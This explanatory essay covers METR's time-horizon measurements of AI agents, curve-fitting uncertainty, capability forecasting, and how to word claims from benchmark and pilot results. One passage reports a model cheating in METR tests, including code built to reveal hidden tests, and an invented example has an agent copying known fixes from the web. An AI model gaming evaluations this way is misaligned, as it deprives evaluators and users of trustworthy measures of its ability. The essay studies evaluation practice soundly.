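*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a skilled person a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and the longest task takes about 30 hours.

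METR first pays experienced people to do the tasks against the clock. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one engineer needs 30 minutes and another needs 120, the task's length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes. An AI agent then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

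P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the numbers that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, h was 59 minutes. The value of β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

The 59 minutes is how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster. The model's chance of success also varies from one one-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs the same two-hour task done every week could easily find that the model always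 fails it.

The curve is most reliable at lengths where METR has many tasks, but even there a longer horizon can be hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

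### From 50 percent reliability to 80 percent

Most work requires a success rate well above 50 percent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple way to estimate horizons at other success rates. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in the time a person would need. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance, halving with every additional h minutes:

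P(success) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Setting the success rate to 0.8 gives t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, where h is the 50 percent horizon, so the 80 percent horizon should be 0.322 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that predicts 19 minutes, close to the 15 minutes METR measured.

The half-life rule's prediction was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. METR put the model's 50 percent horizon at 289 minutes on the original set of tasks, which under the rule implies an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, less than a third of that.

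The gap is less certain than it appears, because both horizons come from a fitted curve. The 95 percent interval for the 289-minute estimate runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had generally lowered 80 percent horizons. It also found that failures on very easy tasks can distort the curve. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, but its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Since this change only turned failures into passes, the fall came entirely from the shape of the curve.

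Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raised their 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. If both of the largest changes applied to Opus 4.5, the half-life rule would predict an 80 percent horizon of about 60 minutes, and the measured value would be 54. The choice of curve could therefore explain much of the gap between the prediction and the measurement. A 50 percent horizon is still a poor basis for a claim about 80 percent reliability, because the choice of curve can change the 80 percent horizon by a factor of two even with test results at the relevant lengths.

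Rankings at one reliability level may not hold at another either. Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon was much longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, which was 173 minutes. At 80 percent, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon was 32 minutes, five minutes longer than Opus 4.5's, but that difference is too small to show which model was more reliable.

Claims about very high reliability depend even more on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.5, the half-life rule gives a 99 percent horizon of about 4 minutes, while the logistic curve through METR's two values gives 7 seconds. METR doesn't report horizons at 99 percent because measuring them would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

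A failed prediction also doesn't show that the chance of failure changes during a task. Suppose half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 3,000 minutes. The average success rate falls to 80 percent at about 22 minutes and to 50 percent at about 147 minutes. The ratio of these times is 0.15 instead of 0.322, even though the failure rate is constant during each task. Ord had noted in a footnote that mixing tasks could have this effect.

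Ord (2026) concluded that agents' failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a horizon curve can't establish this, because failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task can all produce the same curve. Comparing repeated runs of the same task provides more information. On METR's original tasks, this comparison suggests that failure rates rise during a task for the five leading models, but it depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. The same pattern could appear because human time is only a loose measure of difficulty. Researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

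### Beyond the longest tasks

The table compares two curves for Opus 4.5, both with a 50 percent horizon of 289 minutes. One is the half-life curve, and the other is the logistic curve that also passes through 80 percent at 27 minutes. They differ moderately at the task lengths METR tested most and enormously at longer ones.

| Time a person needs | Success on the half-life curve | Success on the logistic curve |
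|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 0.3% | 22% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 0% | 11% |

METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so its results can't show which of the last two rows is more accurate, and both curves could be wrong. As with any kind of task missing from a benchmark, the score doesn't determine the success rate on these longer tasks, even if a smooth curve makes that rate look certain.

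The evidence becomes sparse even below 30 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. It had timed people on only 5 of these and used estimates for the rest. METR's analysis suggests that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of four. In May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

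A handful of tasks can change a strong model's horizon by hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set, but 7 hours 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had made public. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, which would have been an obvious explanation for the gap. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just especially good at the optimization problems among the public tasks.

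Cheating caused a larger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests. The model's time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent interval |
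|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting attempts that involved cheating as failures makes sense for measuring how often the model does the work as instructed. But it may understate what the model could do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three values robust.

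METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This approach was reasonable, but because the conclusion relies partly on the trend, it can't also be used as evidence that the trend continued.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's plot ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. It therefore does not include GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September.

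### Messier tasks and other kinds of work

Besides being longer than METR's tasks, month-long projects often have unclear goals, involve other people and change while the work is under way. Kwa and colleagues rated the "messiness" of their longer tasks by counting how many of 16 such features each one had. The average was 3.2 and no task had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

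Among tasks of the same length, the success rate was about 8 points lower for each additional feature. If that trend continued, success on a research paper with 12 features would be about 70 points lower than on the average task, but this again extrapolates beyond anything METR tested. The 8-point figure may also be too high, because the researchers chose features they expected to cause trouble for the models of the time.

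Models improved at a similar pace on messy and tidy tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025. This is good evidence that progress wasn't confined to the tidiest tasks, though even the messier group was tidy compared with most office projects.

Grading is another difference. A program scores all of METR's tasks, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In a METR study, maintainers also rejected many patches that had passed automated tests.

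The human times also depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues gave several real issues from their own code to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The agents' results matched what the contractors' times predicted. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for an employee who knows the code well, though this estimate comes from only a few issues.

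In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, so a software horizon can't be used to estimate the horizon for legal work or video editing. In some fields, a horizon may mean little. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that the time a task takes people barely predicted whether models succeeded at understanding videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found it a weak predictor across a broad range of work tasks.

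### Forecasting future models

A forecast from the trend can still be useful when each model's horizon is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they are more confident in that rate than in any single model's horizon. If METR's one-hour tasks are unusually easy, the estimated horizon will be too long for every model near that level. An error that all the models share moves the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

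Shared errors also have a fairly small effect on a forecast. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours takes eight more doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. If o1's true horizon was half as long, the forecast date moves one doubling later, or 0.6 years, whereas if the true doubling time is twice as long, the date moves 4.8 years later.

So the forecast depends mostly on the growth rate, which is also uncertain. When METR expanded its set of tasks, its estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Because the errors differed between models, correcting them changed the growth rate. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the one since 2024 fell from 109 to 89.

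Horizons have since grown rapidly, as forecast, but faster than the original rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, and doubling every seven months would have raised that to a little over three hours a year later. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out roughly a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 12-hour estimate is imprecise, but even the 7-hour estimate that excludes public tasks is twice what the old rate predicts. Kwa and colleagues had noted that growth might have sped up since 2024.

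The plausible growth rates still give fairly similar dates. On the expanded set, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, which would have to double about five times to reach a month. That would take 1.2 years at the fastest of METR's rates (a doubling every 89 days) and 2.7 years at the slowest (every 196 days). Both figures are based on a constant growth rate, and Kwa and colleagues say that most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and differences between the tasks and real work.

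*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends the trend further, to tasks that take a person a year. It leaves out models with horizons above 16 hours because METR considers those values unreliable, but dropping models because they scored high can make the remaining trend look too slow. The paper also tests whether a line fitted to earlier models predicts later ones, and rightly says that passing this test can't show the line will hold for future models.

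Longer tasks could also change what the trend measures. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance why tasks that take people longer should keep getting harder for AI at the rate they have so far. If 100-hour tasks are only slightly harder for models than 30-hour ones, a small improvement could more than triple a model's horizon. If they are much harder, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

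A forecast about future models therefore needs different evidence from a claim about one model on longer tasks. The forecast needs a steady trend across many models, and it can be right even if nobody knows how any current model would do on a month-long project. Adding more models to the trend wouldn't show how a current model would do. Someone has to give that model long projects, or divide a project into shorter pieces that people can check one at a time. If the pieces resemble tasks METR has tested, METR's curve for the model gives a rough idea of how often it will complete each one.

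## Writing the claim that the evidence supports

After checking a score, someone has to write down what it supports, often for people who will act on the claim without seeing the evidence. In an invented example, a payments firm wants a coding agent to work through the backlog of tasks in its own repository. One candidate passes the tests on 400 of the 500 tasks in a public benchmark, or 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The engineering manager would like to tell the board, "This agent can do 80 percent of our coding work."

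### Cutting the claim down

The manager checks each part of the claim and keeps only what the benchmark result supports.

| Words in the claim | What the manager finds | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| "This agent" | The score is for version 3.2 of the model in its developer's harness, which the firm won't use | "Version 3.2, in its developer's harness" |
| "can do" | Automated tests graded the work, and METR found that maintainers reject many patches that pass such tests | "passed the tests on" |
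| "80 percent" | The margin doesn't allow for faulty tests or contamination, and the tasks have been public for two years | "400 of 500" |
| "our" | The tasks come from open-source Python projects, while a third of the firm's code is in another language | "tasks from public Python projects" |
| "coding work" | Every task is a bug with a written report, while the firm's staff also build new features | "bug fixes" |

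The manager also reads the transcripts of 40 randomly chosen passing attempts and finds that the agent copied the original fix from the web in two of them. If it did so in 5 percent of all 400 passes, about 20 passes are not evidence of programming ability, and the score without them would be 76 percent.

The remaining claim is "Version 3.2, in its developer's harness, passed the tests on 400 of 500 bug fixes from public Python projects." It is true, but the board can't do much with it. Most of what the manager had to cut relied on extrapolation, one of the five inferences that can lead from a score to a decision.

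The benchmark does support a claim about rank. The candidate is near the top of this benchmark and of two other coding benchmarks with different makers and formats, so it is probably better at the firm's tasks than most of the models below it. That is enough to put it on a shortlist, because if the manager is wrong, the firm loses only the few days it takes to try it out.

The opposite mistake, leaving a suitable model off the list, is harder to notice because the firm never tries that model. The manager could guard against this by adding one lower-scoring model from another developer, especially one that does well on tasks like the firm's.

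### Deciding what to measure

The board mainly wants to know whether the agent will save time. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of time saved, that a typical task takes 120 minutes by hand, trying the agent takes 40 minutes, and an acceptable result needs another 30 minutes. The agent then saves time if more than 40 / (120 − 30), or 44 percent, of its results are acceptable. The benchmark score is well above 44 percent, but it isn't an acceptance rate, so the firm still has to measure that rate on its own tasks.

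The manager sets the rules before the pilot starts. A computer draws 60 tasks at random from the backlog, because staff might pick tasks that suit an agent. The agent gets one attempt at each task in the harness the firm plans to use. A result counts as accepted if a reviewer would merge it after about half an hour of changes, and attempts that run out of time count as failures.

Reviewers accept 33 of the 60, or 55 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 42 to 67 percent. At a 55 percent acceptance rate, the average task takes about 110 minutes, 10 minutes less than without the agent. It would take about 100 minutes at 67 percent and about 122 at 42 percent, which is slightly longer than without the agent. The agent therefore probably saves time, though the pilot doesn't rule out a small loss.

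Halving the width of the interval would take about 240 tasks. The firm would do better to start using the agent and keep counting, since even at the bottom of the interval it would lose only two minutes per task. If a bad change could send customers' money to the wrong account, the firm would also need to know how often reviewers accept harmful changes by mistake, which this pilot doesn't measure.

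The pilot doesn't show why the agent did so much worse than on the benchmark, because the tasks, harness and grader all changed at once. It also doesn't give the firm a reliable way to convert another model's score into an acceptance rate.

The results also depend on the mix of tasks. Reviewers accepted 24 of the 36 bug fixes (67 percent) and 9 of the 24 new features (38 percent). If new features grew from 40 to 70 percent of the backlog, the expected acceptance rate would fall to about 46 percent, barely above the break-even point. Both group rates are rough, with margins of error of 15 points or more.

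The manager can now write a claim that the board can use:

"Our reviewers accepted version 3.2's changes on 33 of 60 tasks drawn at random from our backlog, with one attempt per task in our harness. We expect an acceptance rate of 42 to 67 percent on that backlog. This estimate expires after six months, or sooner if the model version or harness changes, or if new features become more than half of the backlog."

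The claim mentions the backlog because urgent bugs never get there. Staff fix those the same day, and the agent might do better or worse on them.

When the estimate expires, the firm can start with a smaller check on 20 new tasks and repeat the full pilot if reviewers accept six or fewer. The chance of that result is about 2 percent if the true rate is still 55 percent, and 79 percent if it has fallen to 25 percent. But a fall to 45 percent would trigger a full pilot only 13 percent of the time, so passing the check doesn't show that the rate is unchanged. The tasks have to be new because the repository may now contain the fixes for the old ones.

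### What official guidance asks for

The closest official guidance to this case is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST announced the draft on January 30, 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until March 31, including from procurement specialists. NIST describes the practices as voluntary and preliminary, and accepts that benchmark evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". It had probably not finished the document by late July, when new international guidance still linked to the draft.

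Practice 3.3 of the draft is the most relevant to the manager's claim. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the practice's title as "Report qualified claims". The draft also includes external validity among its principles for designing a test. Someone still has to judge which qualifications matter. The firm could have added a dozen accurate qualifications about the benchmark without mentioning that its own code is partly in another language.

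The Princeton researchers support the practice but want NIST to treat reliability as a separate goal from accuracy. They ran 14 models more than 500 times in total and found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They call these findings preliminary, and they used a limited set of benchmarks.

Their distinction matters for the firm, which ran each task only once. If the agent has a 55 percent chance of success on every task, it would complete about 15 of the 27 rejected tasks on a second attempt. If it always fails on the same 27, a second attempt wouldn't help, but staff could learn to recognize such tasks and do them themselves. The researchers run each task five times to tell these patterns apart. They also want claims to specify whether a person will check the work, since 90 percent accuracy may be enough with a reviewer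 and too low without one.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance and regulatory compliance, and asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training. An insurer may never see the full report, which is a good reason to put the scope and expiry in the claim itself.

The international guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies from nine countries and the EU. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced in July that the guidance was complete. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, builds on NIST's draft and asks evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is related to it in concept, or predicts an outcome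 they care about. For the payments firm, the benchmark is related in concept, and nobody has shown that it predicts acceptance.

The network also wants test conditions to match conditions of use "as far as is practical", and suggests using automated evaluations for screening, alongside periodic human review. The firm used its benchmark and pilot similarly. However, the network leaves the interpretation of results out of scope, so its guidance helps an evaluator produce a sound score but doesn't cover the claims based on it.

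Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) observed that no standards existed for the quality of general-purpose AI evaluations and proposed four requirements: internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility". The network defines external validity as "whether results obtained under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions".

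The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) explains that this part of the EU code, the Safety and Security Chapter, applies to developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It therefore places no duty on the payments firm. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that developers can also comply with the EU's AI Act in another way, and gives August 2, 2026 as the date when enforcement by the European Commission starts.

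A developer required to demonstrate external validity must still judge which real-world conditions count and how much evidence is enough. A general-purpose model has too many uses to test them all. For dangerous uses, the relevant conditions include a skilled person trying hard to get the most out of the model. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes a related rule in the code, under which developers must use methods that bring out a model's full ability and that suit both likely misusers and the expected use. A score from such a test may be a good estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve but overstate what a firm would get from the model in an ordinary harness.

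Some official work comes closer to the firm's pilot. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that NIST will help the General Services Administration, which runs a platform where US agencies try out models, to choose and interpret benchmarks and to test models in real federal workflows. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, covers how to assess real-world outcomes. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method that organizations can use to build their own evaluations. In November 2026, NIST also invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about uplift, which is the improvement in what people can do when an AI system helps them.

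### Wording for four kinds of claim

The table gives sample wording for each kind of claim, using the invented case. "Version 3.2" stands for the model, harness and number of attempts the testers used, and a real claim should name all three.

| Claim about | Model wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| These items | "Version 3.2 passed the tests on 400 of the benchmark's 500 tasks." | A correctly recorded run |
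| Items like them | "On new tasks that the same people collect in the same way, we expect version 3.2 to pass between 76 and 84 percent." | A representative sample of tasks, sound tests, and no sign of contamination or copied answers |
| Rank on related tasks | "On related coding tasks, version 3.2 will probably do better than version 2.0 of its rival. We don't know how often either will succeed." | A clear lead on several benchmarks that differ in source and format, with no sign of targeted training |
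| Level in use | "Our reviewers will accept between 42 and 67 percent of version 3.2's changes on tasks from our current backlog." | A random sample of the firm's tasks, with its own harness and reviewers |

The firm can't use the wording about items like those in the benchmark as it stands, because the manager found copied fixes among the passes. It would have to rerun the benchmark without web access or give a lower and wider range. It can use the wording about the model's level in use without establishing what the benchmark measures, because that claim is based entirely on the pilot.

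Failures need equally careful wording. Reviewers rejected the agent's work on 27 tasks, which supports the claim that it "did not produce an acceptable change in one attempt in our harness", but not that it "can't do" those tasks. The difference hardly matters for planning next month's work if the firm will use the agent in the same way, but it matters a great deal if the firm is deciding whether the agent could do damage with access to the payment system, because someone trying to misuse it could make many attempts with better tools.
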